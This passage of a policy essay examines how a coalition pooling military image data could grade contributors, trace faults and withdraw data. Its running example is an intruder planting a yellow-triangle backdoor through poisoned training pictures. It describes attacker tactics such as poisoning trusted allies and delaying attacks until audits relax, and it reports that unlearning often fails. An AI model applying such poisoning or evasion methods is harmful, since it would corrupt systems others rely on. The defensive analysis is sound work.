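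The captains also estimated the chance that a report with a given grade was true. A one-step drop in the number lowered their estimates by about 15 percentage points on average, and a one-step drop in the letter lowered them by about 7. They gave an E1 report a roughly 75 percent chance of being true, and an A5 report 38 percent. They mostly agreed on the order of the grades but not on the probability each one implied. "Fairly reliable" and "possibly true" each implied a 40 percent chance to one captain and 80 percent to another.

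Only 10 of the 37 treated the letter and the number as independent, as the Army's manual required. When asked directly, 24 said they could not really make the two judgments separately. Samet concluded that the Army should replace both grades with a single probability that a report was true, and keep a separate running record of each source's reliability.

Later experiments make the code look a little better. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to consider information with various grades. The analysts rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy it was likely to be, and how likely they would be to use it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 175 members of the public.

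In both groups, a better letter and a better number each raised the ratings by broadly similar amounts. The analysts thought E1 information more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but showed no such preference between A3 and C1. When asked about trustworthiness, they always favoured the better letter. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the captains may have relied more on the number because they were judging a concrete event, an attack on a camp.

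An earlier study of 57 analysts (Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu, 2023) suggested that people give less consistent answers when the letter and number conflict. Kelly and colleagues found that this result probably came from how the study scored consistency. With a different scoring rule, people were most consistent when the two grades differed moderately. So it is unclear whether grades such as A5 confuse people more than other grades do.

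Perhaps more worrying, the analysts and the public answered so similarly, although 62 percent of the analysts knew the scales and only 13 percent of the public did. Working as an analyst may not make someone good at reading the code. Irwin and Mandel proposed in 2019 that evaluators work through a standard list of questions about each piece of information. This might help, though Baker and Mace's flow diagram is a reason not to expect too much.

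These studies tested how people assign and read the grades, mostly without using real reports. They did not test whether B2 reports turn out to be true more often than C3 reports, which is what a coalition would most want to know before adopting the code.

### Grades that somebody can measure

Training data is easier to check than an agent's reports. An officer may never learn whether a report was true, but a second team can re-annotate 1,000 of State D's pictures and count the disagreements. A coalition could therefore base grades on measurements instead of impressions. The scheme below is a suggestion, and its thresholds are illustrative.

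The letter would apply to a collection line, meaning the pictures that one group of units takes with one type of camera and one team annotates. It would depend on the line's past error rate and on how well the contributor controls the files between the camera and the pool. The number would apply to a single batch from that line and depend on how well the batch agrees with data somebody else collected.

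| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Error rate below 0.5 percent in past audits; cameras sign each file; partners have inspected the annotation site |
| B | Error rate below 1 percent; the contributor signs files on arrival at a national store |
| C | Error rate of 1 to 3 percent, or incomplete records of who handled the files |
| D | Error rate of 3 to 10 percent, or a long gap in those records |
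| E | Error rate above 10 percent, or an intrusion that nobody has fully investigated |
| F | No audits yet |
| 1 | Another state photographed the same equipment independently, and the annotations agree |
| 2 | A model trained only on other states' data agrees with nearly all the annotations |
| 3 | That model agrees with most of them |
| 4 | That model disagrees with many of them, and nobody can explain why |
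| 5 | Independent pictures contradict the annotations |
| 6 | Nobody else has comparable pictures |

The audits can be small. If a second team checks 300 pictures at random and finds no errors, the coalition can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, the team would have to check about 3,000.

Suppose State D's annotators normally make honest mistakes in 1 percent of pictures, and the intruder then adds false annotations to 1,000 of its 50,000 tank pictures. An audit of 1,000 pictures should now find about 30 errors instead of 10, a large enough jump for somebody to notice even if nobody spots the triangles. The audit would not detect 20 pictures with correct annotations and a hidden trigger, like those in the T-shirt experiment, because they would contain no errors to count.

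Grade 6 would help protect contributions like State C's radar pictures, which robust averaging tends to discard. Under the code, a good collection line with no comparable data elsewhere gets B6. State C's record is good, but nobody can yet check this batch. That is a reason to ask State C for more evidence rather than drop its pictures.

Samet suggested keeping separate reliability ratings for the different kinds of information a source supplies. This would suit training data well, because State C may supply excellent data on radars and careless data on trucks, and a single letter for the whole country would hide the difference. It would also help if one team set the letter and another set the number without seeing the letter. Otherwise most batches may well end up as B2, as the Army's field reports did.

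The letter's main weakness is that it does not distinguish incompetence from dishonesty. A line could get an E because its annotators are incompetent or because a hostile service controls its server, and the coalition would want to respond very differently in each case. Kelly and colleagues mention Icard's alternative, which classifies a source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and its content as true, indeterminate or false. A coalition could keep the Admiralty letters but require a short reason for any grade below C. If it cannot tell carelessness from sabotage, it should say so there.

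The number also has a weakness, because grades 1 and 2 assume that the other data is independent. Whoever sets the number needs to know who first collected that data, or they risk false corroboration, as in the Curveball case.

### Methods that already judge data by its source

Machine-learning researchers have developed some of the necessary tools without using the Admiralty code. Baracaldo and colleagues proposed one in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). Their method groups training examples by source, such as a particular device, then trains a model with and without each group and compares the results on test data. If the model does better without a group, the method removes that group as suspicious. Judging whole groups makes sense because a single bad example rarely changes a model enough to measure.

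In the four-state pool, this would work well against a careless annotation team whose mistakes lower the model's accuracy. It would probably miss the yellow triangle, because State D's other 49,000 pictures are useful and the model would score worse without them. Comparing the two models' answers picture by picture would be a better test for the triangle.

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues published in 2021, grades the partners in a federated system in every round. The server collects a small set of clean examples and trains on them itself. It then compares the direction of each partner's update with the direction of its own:

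trust score = max(0, cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two updates. A partner's score is 1 if its update points the same way as the server's, 0.5 if the two are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are 90 degrees or more apart. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own before averaging them with these scores as weights, so State D's intruder would gain nothing by multiplying an update by 20.

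This score is closer to the code's number than to its letter, because it measures agreement in one round and ignores the partner's history. It also has no equivalent of grade 6, so State C's update may get a low score only because the server has no pictures of the radar.

There are also grades for whole datasets. Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri (2025), in *Compliance Rating Scheme*, rate public datasets used to train AI that generates pictures, video and other media. A dataset starts at G and moves up one letter for each of six conditions it meets:

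1. Its makers explain how they gathered and processed the data, in enough detail for somebody else to reproduce it.
2. The licence of every item allows the way the dataset uses it.
3. The dataset flags any item whose permissions are unclear.
4. People can ask for their work to be removed if they had not consented.
5. A dated log lists every change to the items or their annotations.
6. Each item's provenance record names the dataset and how long it will keep the item.

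They tried the scheme on four datasets. A collection of AI-generated videos of people doing things around the house got a B, and a set of 39,070 bird pictures got a C. MS COCO, a collection of more than 300,000 annotated pictures, got an F, and a set of TikTok dance videos got a G. MS COCO is among the best-known datasets in image recognition, so a bad grade evidently does not mean a dataset is useless for training.

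A military pool would benefit from the first and fifth conditions. A change log would help expose an intruder who altered a file a month after the fighting had moved elsewhere. But the scheme mainly measures whether data is lawful and well documented, and none of its conditions tests for poison. State D could meet all six and get an A even if its contribution contained 1,000 poisoned tank examples. A coalition that used both systems would need to specify which "A" it meant.

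The scheme would also suit a coalition badly because it counts an opt-out for creators as much as a log of changes, although the log matters far more when somebody is looking for sabotage. But two people who check the same six conditions should usually arrive at the same letter. Baker and Mace found less agreement than that among officers using the Admiralty numbers.

### What a bad grade should change

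The obvious way to use a grade is to make poorly graded pictures count for less in training. Each picture i gets a weight wᵢ, and the model minimises

weighted average loss = Σ (wᵢ × lossᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the coalition gives each of State D's 50,000 pictures a weight of 0.5 and every other picture a weight of 1. The total weight is then 950,000 + 25,000 = 975,000. The 1,000 poisoned pictures have a combined weight of 500, which is about 0.05 percent of the total instead of 0.1 percent.

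That may not be nearly enough, since one detector learned a backdoor from 20 poisoned pictures, and the number of poisoned pictures may matter more than their share of the data. To reduce 1,000 poisoned pictures to the weight of 20, the coalition would have to give State D a weight of 0.02. State D's 49,000 good pictures would then count as only 980, so the coalition might as well leave them out.

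Even that comparison may overstate the benefit of weighting. A low weight makes each adjustment towards the triangle smaller, but no unpoisoned picture reverses it, so the adjustments may add up over many passes through the data.

Weighting is a better remedy for honest mistakes. If State D's annotators often confuse two types of truck, the other states' pictures of those trucks help correct the model's errors, and halving State D's weight gives those pictures more influence.

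Grades would probably be more useful for deciding where to inspect. Suppose the coalition can check only 10,000 pictures, and an attacker has hidden 20 recognisable poisoned ones in State D's contribution. If the inspectors spread their checks evenly over the pool, they will look at 500 of State D's pictures and have about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If they devote half their checks to State D because of its grade, the chance rises to about 88 percent.

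The coalition could also use grades to decide how data enters the pool. It might quarantine batches graded D, E or F until somebody has checked them. If it cannot train a separate comparison model leaving out each contributor's data, it could begin with the contributor that has the worst grade. For some uses it might exclude low-graded data altogether. A drone that looks for targets on its own needs stricter limits than software that suggests pictures to an analyst.

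### Trusted allies, patient attackers

Good grades can make an attacker's work easier. In the example above, checking more of State D's pictures means checking fewer from the other three states. If the 20 poisoned pictures were among State A's 600,000, the chance of finding one would fall from about 18 percent to about 10 percent. An intelligence service that knew the grades would therefore try to penetrate the most trusted ally.

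Grading the source and the item separately gives some protection. Even if State A's record earns an A, a batch that contradicts other data should be graded no higher than A4. But this protection disappears if the number always follows the letter, as it mostly did in the Army exercise, which is the strongest reason to have different people set the two. The coalition could also keep the grades secret and require a minimum number of checks for every batch, whatever its grade.

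An intruder could also leave State D's files alone for a year while its audits improve, then start poisoning them once the state's grade reaches A. Past audits show only that earlier batches were good, so the coalition can learn little from them about what a recent intruder has done.

Three rules would make this harder. Grades should expire, so that a line has to keep passing audits. Auditors should choose pictures at random after a batch arrives, because an attacker who knew the sample in advance would leave those pictures clean. Each contributor should submit a digital fingerprint of every file before the auditors choose, so that they can detect any file swapped afterwards. Auditors could also slip pictures with known answers into an annotator's normal work, which might catch somebody who is only occasionally dishonest.

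These measures would not stop an attacker who poisons a very small number of correctly annotated pictures. They would at least force that attacker to supply a lot of good data first and to risk detection in every new batch.

### Telling an ally that its data is a D

Grades could also cause political trouble. An intelligence officer can quietly give a foreign agent a D, but a coalition that gives one of its members a D is judging a government. The member may object, stop contributing or give its partners worse grades in return. Officials who expect this will be tempted to give everyone a B, and the grades would then no longer distinguish reliable contributors from unreliable ones.

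Grading collection lines instead of countries should help. An ally can more easily accept "the thermal pictures from this annotation team have a 4 percent error rate" than "your data is not usually reliable", and can see what to fix. The coalition should grade every state's lines by the same rules, including those of its largest member. If that member's data never gets below an A, the others will reasonably suspect that the grades reflect rank.

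Alternatively, each state could grade the others privately. That would avoid most of the quarrels, but doubts might fail to reach the people who needed them, as they did with Curveball. If State B privately downgraded State D after finding strange tank pictures, States A and C would keep training on those pictures.

A reasonable compromise would be to share the measurements and let each state choose its own grades. All four would learn that an audit had found 30 errors in 1,000 pictures, and each could decide what that meant for its own models. Sharing numbers would also avoid the trouble Samet found with words such as "fairly reliable", which captains interpreted very differently. NATO's intelligence staff made a similar case for numbers in 1970, partly because, according to Samet, numbers are equally easy to understand in every language.

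Even the measurements would be sensitive. A published list of which units' cameras produce poor pictures could help an enemy, and State D may not want its allies to know that its records have gaps. The coalition could replace unit names with codes, as Ukraine could on its platform, but an ally would still have to trust its partners with some embarrassing facts.

### Tracing a fault back to the data

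Audits catch problems before training, but sometimes the first sign will come afterwards, when a drone mistakes a tank for a truck. To decide whose data to downgrade, the coalition will need a way to trace the model's mistake to the pictures that caused it.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for this, called TracIn. Developers save copies of the model at several points during training. For each copy, software works out which way a training picture would push the parameters, and which way they would have to move to make the model more confident of its mistake. It multiplies the two sets of changes together, parameter by parameter, and adds up the results:

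influence of training picture z on mistake t = Σ ηₖ × (gₖ(z) · gₖ(t))

The sum runs over the saved copies, where ηₖ is the size of the training steps at copy k and gₖ lists how the loss on a picture changes with each parameter. For the misclassified tank, the software calculates the loss as if "civilian truck" were the right answer. A training picture gets a high score if it pushed the model towards that answer.

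In the example, falsely annotated pictures of tanks with yellow triangles should score highly. If the pool has kept its records, the coalition can then group the highest-scoring pictures by collection line. If 900 of the top 1,000 came from one annotation team in State D, the coalition would have a very good reason to lower that team's grade and check the rest of its work.

This is practical for a model of modest size. Working out one picture's push takes about as much computing as training on it once, so scoring a million pictures against ten saved copies takes roughly as much as ten passes through the pool. The coalition could avoid most of that computing by starting with tanks and trucks. It would also need the original pictures and the saved copies, which an ally that received only a finished model would not have.

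The result would still be evidence rather than proof, because ordinary pictures of trucks also push the model towards "truck". Some of them will get high scores, so inspectors would have to look at the pictures before blaming anyone. The method also needs an example of the mistake, so inspectors would have nothing to trace until the enemy had painted triangles on its tanks.

A contributor's grade should not fall when a model fails because it was trained on too few winter pictures. If the coalition lowered a grade after every model failure, members would learn to withhold their difficult pictures.

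## Originator control and the withdrawal of data from a trained model

Once inspectors have traced a fault to one annotation team, the coalition still has to find every model trained on the team's pictures and undo what those models learned from them. Originator control could help with the search. It gives the agency that produced a piece of information a say over who else receives it, so someone has to track where it goes. Undoing what a model has learned is a harder, technical problem.

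### What the marking requires

The ORCON marking took effect in the United States on 5 October 1975. The original rule, in CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking* (1975), barred recipients from sending a marked document beyond their own headquarters. They could extract information from it for other reports only if the originator agreed and set the conditions. The 1983 rules, in CIA's *Security Controls on the Dissemination of Intelligence Information*, limit permission to the purpose the originator has approved, so an agency must ask again before using the information for anything else.

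The current version is *Application of Dissemination Controls* (ICPG 710.1), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. A U.S. Army list of regulations dates it to 25 July 2012. ODNI seems not to have amended it since. The office's index, *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance*, notes a 2022 update to another document but none to this one.

Agencies may use the ORCON marking only on classified intelligence that meets at least one of six criteria. For example, the information might identify a source that an enemy could then counter, or a foreign government might have insisted on the marking. Agencies must decide case by case, and may not use ORCON where another marking would give enough protection.

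An originator must review a request for further distribution within three days. It can take longer if it explains why, though generally no more than seven days. For urgent requests, such as those connected with a military operation, the limit is 24 hours. If the originator refuses, it must give written reasons, and the requesting agency can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

The guidance also encourages originators to approve likely recipients and uses in advance, in a form that both people and software can read. Recipients have to keep an electronic record of any further distribution.

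Governments apply a similar **third-party rule** to each other's intelligence. In a 1961 agreement, Britain and the United States promised not to pass each other's classified information to a third government without approval, or use it for any purpose other than the one given. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) published the wording after the group sued several US agencies.

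Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described the same rule in a decision available from GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. According to the court, the originator can consent, so the ban is not absolute, and the receiving state has to make reasonable efforts to get that consent. The court added that no legal sanction makes states comply. Presumably they comply mainly because a service that breaks the rule can expect to receive less next time.

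### Twelve hours late

ORCON caused problems within weeks. By 7 November 1975, a memo in CIA's *DCID 1/7, ORCON Control Marking* (1975) admitted that nobody had expected such wide use of a marking meant to be very restrictive, and asked every agency to review its use of ORCON.

On the same day, the Defense Intelligence Agency complained that one of its warnings about Syria had reached the US commander in Europe 12 hours late because officials had disagreed about what ORCON allowed and then had to remove the sensitive parts. The agency also feared that a strict reading of the rule would keep other agencies out of its reference library, which is probably the closest thing in the 1975 papers to a pooled dataset.

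The CIA was less worried. One of its offices already cleared requests around the clock and thought the rule had not seriously delayed the most important publications. The CIA refused to give blanket permission for sending marked material to commanders.

The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018) reproduces an internal National Security Agency (NSA) article from April 2006. According to the article, a review had found that too many NSA reports still carried the ORCON (originator control) marking and that many of them did not meet the criteria for it. After staff tried to avoid the marking, distribution of counterterrorism reports outside ORCON channels rose by 75 percent.

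That figure suggests that officials had been restricting a lot of material they could share safely. It does not mean that total distribution rose by 75 percent, because some of those reports might otherwise have gone to a smaller group with the marking on. In August 2006, the NSA adopted another policy intended to limit ORCON, according to The Intercept's *New Policy for SIGINT Technical Information* (2019).

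Overuse of ORCON would be a much bigger problem than a 12-hour delay, which would hardly matter to a two-week training run. If officers marked pictures as freely as they marked reports in 1975, a pool of a million pictures could need hundreds of thousands of permissions. The current guidance forbids applying ORCON in a general or arbitrary way, and many anonymised pictures of tanks would not qualify for it. A coalition would therefore do better to borrow the idea of originator control and write its own rule for whole batches of pictures.

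### Is training a form of extraction?

None of these texts mentions training a model. The 1975 rule covers information extracted for use in "other reports", and a list of 25 million parameters is not a report. Intelligence analysts also get better at their jobs by reading marked documents, and nobody asks the originators for permission to use that experience.

But the analogy with an analyst is limited, because a model can memorise some of its training examples, and an ally can copy the model and send it abroad in an afternoon. The originator is supposed to know how others use its information, and it cannot if training does not count as a use.

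The third-party rule is clearer here, because it limits the purpose as well as the recipient. If State C sends State A pictures of a radar so that State A's pilots can avoid it, training a model to find such radars is a different purpose, and State A should ask State C first. A coalition could avoid disputes over this by stating in its founding agreement that training is a use and that contributors must approve it.

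The agreement would also have to cover how the trained model is used. ODNI's guidance bars recipients from taking operational action based on ORCON information without advance permission. If that rule applied to models, State A might need State C's consent before a drone attacked something its model had recognised. Commanders could not work that way, so contributors would have to approve kinds of use in advance, such as flagging images for an analyst or guiding a weapon.

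The guidance already allows agencies to set up shared online workspaces for a particular region or topic. A senior official consults the agencies beforehand, and that consultation counts as approval for posting relevant ORCON material there. Participants cannot pass the material to organisations that have no right to it. A coalition could copy this arrangement by having contributors to a pooled dataset approve certain kinds of training when they join and decide case by case only on unusual requests.

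### Four originators and one model

If State A trains a model on the whole pool, it could claim to be the model's originator, since it did the work and no other state holds the same parameters. But then State D would lose control of its data as soon as somebody trained on it. The other extreme is to treat all four contributors as originators. NATO (2015) allows for more than one originator in a related case, requiring the consent of "the relevant originator(s)" before classified information goes to a contractor in a country outside the alliance.

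With four originators, each state would hold a veto. Suppose each state has an 80 percent chance of answering a request within three days, independently of the others. The chance that all four answer in time is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. State D, which supplied 5 percent of the pictures, could also block the sale of a model that the other three want to export.

A workable division might make State A the originator of the model and each contributor the originator of its own pictures. State A could use and share the model within limits that everyone approved beforehand, and would need fresh consent only to go beyond them. Each contributor would keep the right to know which models had been trained on its pictures and to ask for the pictures to be withdrawn.

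The right of withdrawal also needs limits, because State D might threaten to withdraw its pictures just before an operation it opposes. The coalition could require a contributor to give notice when it withdraws data for political reasons, and remove data immediately only when there is evidence of poisoning.

### What a log adds

After DIA issued its fabrication notice about the Iraqi defector, analysts kept using his report because nobody had connected the notice to it. A log of uses would make that connection for training data. It would have to record which batches went into each training run, which model the run produced, who received the model, and whether anyone used it to annotate new pictures or train another model.

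Suppose State D discovers that an intruder was in its network during March and April. The log shows that the pool accepted two batches from State D in those months, that five of the coalition's 30 models trained on them, and that State B has given one of the five to another country. The coalition can warn the users of those five models the same day and does not have to withdraw the other 25. Without the log, all 30 would be suspect, and the coalition might overlook the other country.

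The records that ODNI requires would not be detailed enough for this. Recipients report figures on further distribution only once a year. They can also share ORCON material within their own organisation without asking the originator, and the guidance counts each intelligence agency as a single organisation. In a log kept this way, the entry might be only "State B", with no record of which of State B's models had used the pictures.

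Partners cannot tell from a log whether anyone has obeyed a recall. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to measure one example's influence on a model's parameters. Partners would have to let inspectors see their training code and records, or trust each other to comply.

### Training again from scratch

The most dependable way to withdraw data is to delete it, discard the model and train a new one without it. If the deleted data included all the poison, the new model cannot have learned the backdoor. Retraining a large model is expensive, and an army may have to manage without its detector until the new one is ready.

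It also fails if some of the poison remains. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) measures this risk with the fraction

γ = poisoned examples identified / all poisoned examples

Retraining a model without the manipulated examples works if all of them have been identified. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers manipulated 1 percent of the training data. Retraining did not remove the harm even when they had identified and excluded 80 percent of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model learns the same trigger from the poisoned examples that nobody found.

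If inspectors found 800 of the 1,000 poisoned pictures from State D, the 200 left in the pool would still be ten times as many as the T-shirt backdoor needed. Better searching would help, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to trace poison from a single example of the model's misbehaviour. But it is safer to withdraw everything that passed through the compromised network during the intrusion, including thousands of good pictures.

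### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed preparing for withdrawals before training starts. They designed the method for people who want a company to delete their personal data, and did not test it against poisoning. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, so that each example is in only one.
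2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. When a new picture arrives, let all the models vote on what it shows.
4. To withdraw an example, delete it and retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

This saves a lot of work if the withdrawn examples are all in one or two shards. If they are scattered at random, the share of the data that needs retraining is roughly

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

where S is the number of shards and K is the number of examples withdrawn. With ten shards, withdrawing one picture means retraining on a tenth of the data. Withdrawing ten pictures means retraining on about 65 percent of it, and 50 pictures on more than 99 percent. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the time saved disappears once the number of withdrawals exceeds about three times the number of shards.

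The four states' pool would divide into ten shards of 100,000 pictures each. If software fills the shards at random, each will contain about 5,000 pictures from State D, and withdrawing them means retraining all ten models. If the coalition groups pictures by contributor instead, State A fills six shards, State B two and a half, State C one and State D half of one. State D's pictures are then all in a single shard, alongside 50,000 of State B's.

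| | Shards filled at random | Shards grouped by contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Shards containing State D's pictures | 10 | 1 |
| Poisoned pictures in each of those shards, if there are 1,000 | about 100 | 1,000 |
| Models that might learn the backdoor | 10 | 1 |
| Pictures to retrain on after withdrawing State D's | 950,000 | 50,000 |

Bourtoule and colleagues confirmed that training time is proportional to the number of examples. If training on the whole pool takes 20 days, retraining after State D's withdrawal would take 19 days with random shards and one day with grouped shards. With grouped shards, the coalition could also switch off the suspect model immediately and keep using the votes of the other nine.

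Grouping might even defeat the backdoor before anyone knows about it. With random shards, each model trains on about 100 poisoned pictures, which could be enough to backdoor all ten. With grouped shards, only one model trains on the pictures with yellow triangles, and the other nine outvote it. This protection would be weaker if States B and C had unknowingly contributed copies of State D's pictures, as in the example of circular reporting.

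The same vote would work against State C's rare radar, because only one of the ten models was trained on images of it and the other nine would probably label it as something else. Grouping by contributor therefore suits a coalition whose members photograph similar equipment, but is a poor choice if they pool data because they photograph different equipment.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a possible way round this for language models. Each data owner trains its own part of the model, called an expert, without sharing data. A router then chooses which experts to use for each input. Users can leave out an owner's expert without further training. Adding the owners' experts to one trained on public data improved results by an average of 41 percent. In an image model built this way, the router could send pictures of the radar to State C's expert, but it might also send pictures of tanks to State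 D's expert, where there would be no vote to counter the backdoor.

### What sharding costs in accuracy

Each model in a sharded system trains on less data, so the combined answer is usually worse. On fairly simple tasks, such as reading house numbers, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy with 20 shards. With more than 20 shards, the loss rose to over 5 points.

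Accuracy fell much more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, sharding lowered accuracy by an average of about 16 points when the models voted. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the model's five best guesses. The loss was much smaller when each model began from one already trained on public pictures. With that start, using ten shards on a collection with 100 categories lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4 points.

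A loss of four points is probably the best available guide for the four states, since they too could start from a public model. That loss is substantial, because the coalition would miss or misidentify more vehicles every day, whether or not anyone ever poisons the pool. A drone would also have to run ten models instead of one, which would take more computing power unless the coalition made each model smaller.

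Bourtoule and colleagues also tested grouping data by how likely it was to be withdrawn. They imagined an organisation with customers in three countries, which supplied 77, 13 and 10 percent of the data, and assumed that people in some countries were more likely to ask for deletion. Putting the data most likely to be withdrawn into a few small shards reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for random shards of equal size. The pictures were of house numbers, so this does not show what happens when each country photographs different equipment.

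Developers using this method can also divide each shard into slices, add them to the training one at a time, and save a copy of the model before each addition. This takes more storage but reduces accuracy little, if at all. If the developers added State D's pictures in date order and the intruder arrived in March, the coalition could go back to the copy saved before the March pictures were added.

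Researchers are still developing this approach. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove a whole category of pictures from a model.

### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Some methods continue training on clean data in the hope of removing the influence of the unwanted examples. Others reverse the adjustments those examples caused, or weaken the parameters that matter most to them. All of these methods are meant to require far less computation than retraining.

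The most thorough test of these methods on poisoned data is *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024, presented at a 2025 conference). Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight methods on an image classifier and a small language model, giving each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. None consistently matched retraining. Some worked against one kind of poison but failed against another, or worked on images but failed on text.

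In one experiment, accuracy fell to about 82 percent when 750 of 50,000 training pictures contained poison meant to damage the model generally. Further training on clean pictures raised it to nearly 88 percent, close to the 89 percent from retraining. But the same method typically failed against poison aimed at particular pictures. A coalition member that checked only its model's accuracy could easily think it had solved the problem while a backdoor remained.

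Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones do, so a correction that uses little compute does not move them back far enough. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, as with the yellow triangle.

A good correction has to use the poisoned examples themselves, so a coalition that finds poisoned pictures should remove them from the pool but keep a sealed copy.

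Later evidence is mixed but mostly supports Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that unlearning often fails to remove the effects of poison. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the defender knew which examples were poisoned. *Position* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as Pawelczyk and colleagues but relies on their experiments, so it is not separate confirmation.

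*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) gives new figures for federated learning, in a simulation where one malicious partner planted a backdoor:

| | Backdoor success rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 84% | – |
| After fast unlearning | 71% | 4 seconds |
| After retraining | 10% | 31 minutes |

The paper recommends the fast method as a first defence, with retraining to follow. However, the backdoor still works seven times in ten after the fast method, so an army that put the model back into service after those four seconds, without retraining it, would be taking nearly the same risk as before.

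In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, one method removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10 percent of the poison. Retraining would leave most of the poison in place in that case. The method failed completely when the manipulation confused two categories, and it noticeably lowered overall accuracy. Schoepf and Foster improved on it, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. Such methods might be useful when investigators know that a small patch is the trigger but cannot find all the pictures that contain it.

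*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) shows that a deletion request can activate a dormant backdoor. A coalition should therefore retest a model after every withdrawal, even when a trusted member requested it.

### Checking that an ally has withdrawn the data

State D may want proof that its pictures no longer influence State A's model. Models tend to be unusually confident about examples they trained on, so the usual test is to check for that confidence. Most of the eight methods did well on this test even though they had not removed the data's influence.

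Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter one. Before training, somebody adds faint random noise to certain pictures and keeps a record of it. Later, software takes the original version of each picture and calculates how the model's loss would change with each pixel. It compares those changes with the recorded noise:

score = (g · ξ) / (ε × |g|)

Here ξ is the noise, ε is its strength and g is the list of changes. If the model never trained on the noisy pictures, the scores should average about zero. A clearly higher average means some of their influence remains. By this test, none of the eight methods fully removed the data.

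State D could prepare a few hundred pictures this way, but State A would have to let inspectors run the test on its model. State D would also have to declare the noise to an inspector beforehand, because the coalition is trying to prevent secret changes to training data.

### Control over the evidence

Originator control could give a coalition a log of uses and a right to recall data, but its main purpose is to protect sources. Under ODNI's guidance, originators should separate details of sources and methods from the intelligence so that they can share the intelligence more widely. For training data, those details include the camera, the unit and the annotator, which an inspector needs to find the rest of the poisoned data.

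The same rule could apply to a warning. Agencies may apply the ORCON marking to assessments of counterintelligence risks and of weaknesses in computer networks. If State D's security service wrote a report on the intruder, State B might read it and still need State D's permission to tell State C. The coalition's agreement should let any member tell the others that a batch is suspect, and give the batch's number, without waiting for the originator's permission.

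Inspectors may have trouble getting access as well. Privacy International notes that governments have treated even their own oversight bodies as third parties, and so kept allies' information from them. However, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) requires that the third-party rule not obstruct oversight of Germany's foreign intelligence service. That judgment concerns the legality of surveillance, but a coalition could apply the same principle to its data inspectors by naming them as authorised recipients from the start.

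A state could also use recall to hide a mistake. If State D had ignored warnings about its network, it might ask its partners to delete every copy of its pictures and the records that came with them. Deletion would stop further training on the poison, but it would also destroy the evidence of how the poison got there. The right to withdraw data from use should therefore not include a right to have the sealed copy destroyed, at least until inspectors from another state have examined it.

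## Release markings on pooled data and on the models made from it

Under originator control, a recipient has to ask the originator before passing information on. A release marking names in advance the countries that may have the information. This should suit a pooled dataset better, because recipients don't have to send a request for each item. Training creates a difficulty, however, because it turns a million marked pictures into a model, which is a long list of numbers with no markings.

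### REL TO, NOFORN and RELIDO

A US intelligence report might carry this line at the top and bottom of every page:

SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR, JPN

"SECRET" is the classification, which reflects how much damage a leak could do. "REL TO" means that the originator has already agreed to share the report with Britain and Japan, but with no other foreign country. Britain would need the originator's permission to pass it to anyone else. Each paragraph has its own short marking, such as "(S//REL TO USA, JPN)", so a reader can see which parts are more restricted.

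ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016) defines two alternatives. **NOFORN** means no foreign government, organisation or person may have the information without the originator's permission. **RELIDO** means the originator lets a designated disclosure official decide who else may have it. RELIDO could be useful for a pool whose members expect others to join, since an official could admit a fifth state without asking every agency that supplied pictures.

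If an ally's information arrives without a release marking, US agencies treat it as NOFORN until the ally or the originating agency decides otherwise. If State A were the United States and State D forgot to mark its pictures, State A might need a new decision before giving a model trained on them to anyone, perhaps even State D.

The manual also distinguishes between showing information to a foreign partner, which is marked DISPLAY ONLY, and giving the partner a copy to keep. Ukraine's platform works much like DISPLAY ONLY, except that a British firm can leave with a model trained on the frames. If the model counts as a copy of them, Ukraine has given away more than it meant to.

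### Is a trained model a new medium?

The most relevant US rule is in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 710, *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (ODNI, 2013). The directive carries control markings forward to "any new format or medium which incorporates the information" unless the originator agrees otherwise. A photograph pasted into a slide therefore keeps its marking, but it is less clear whether a model "incorporates" the photographs it was trained on.

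US classification rules already cover more than copying. *Derivative classification*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), covers "generating in new form" information that is already classified. Training a model on classified data could reasonably be described that way.

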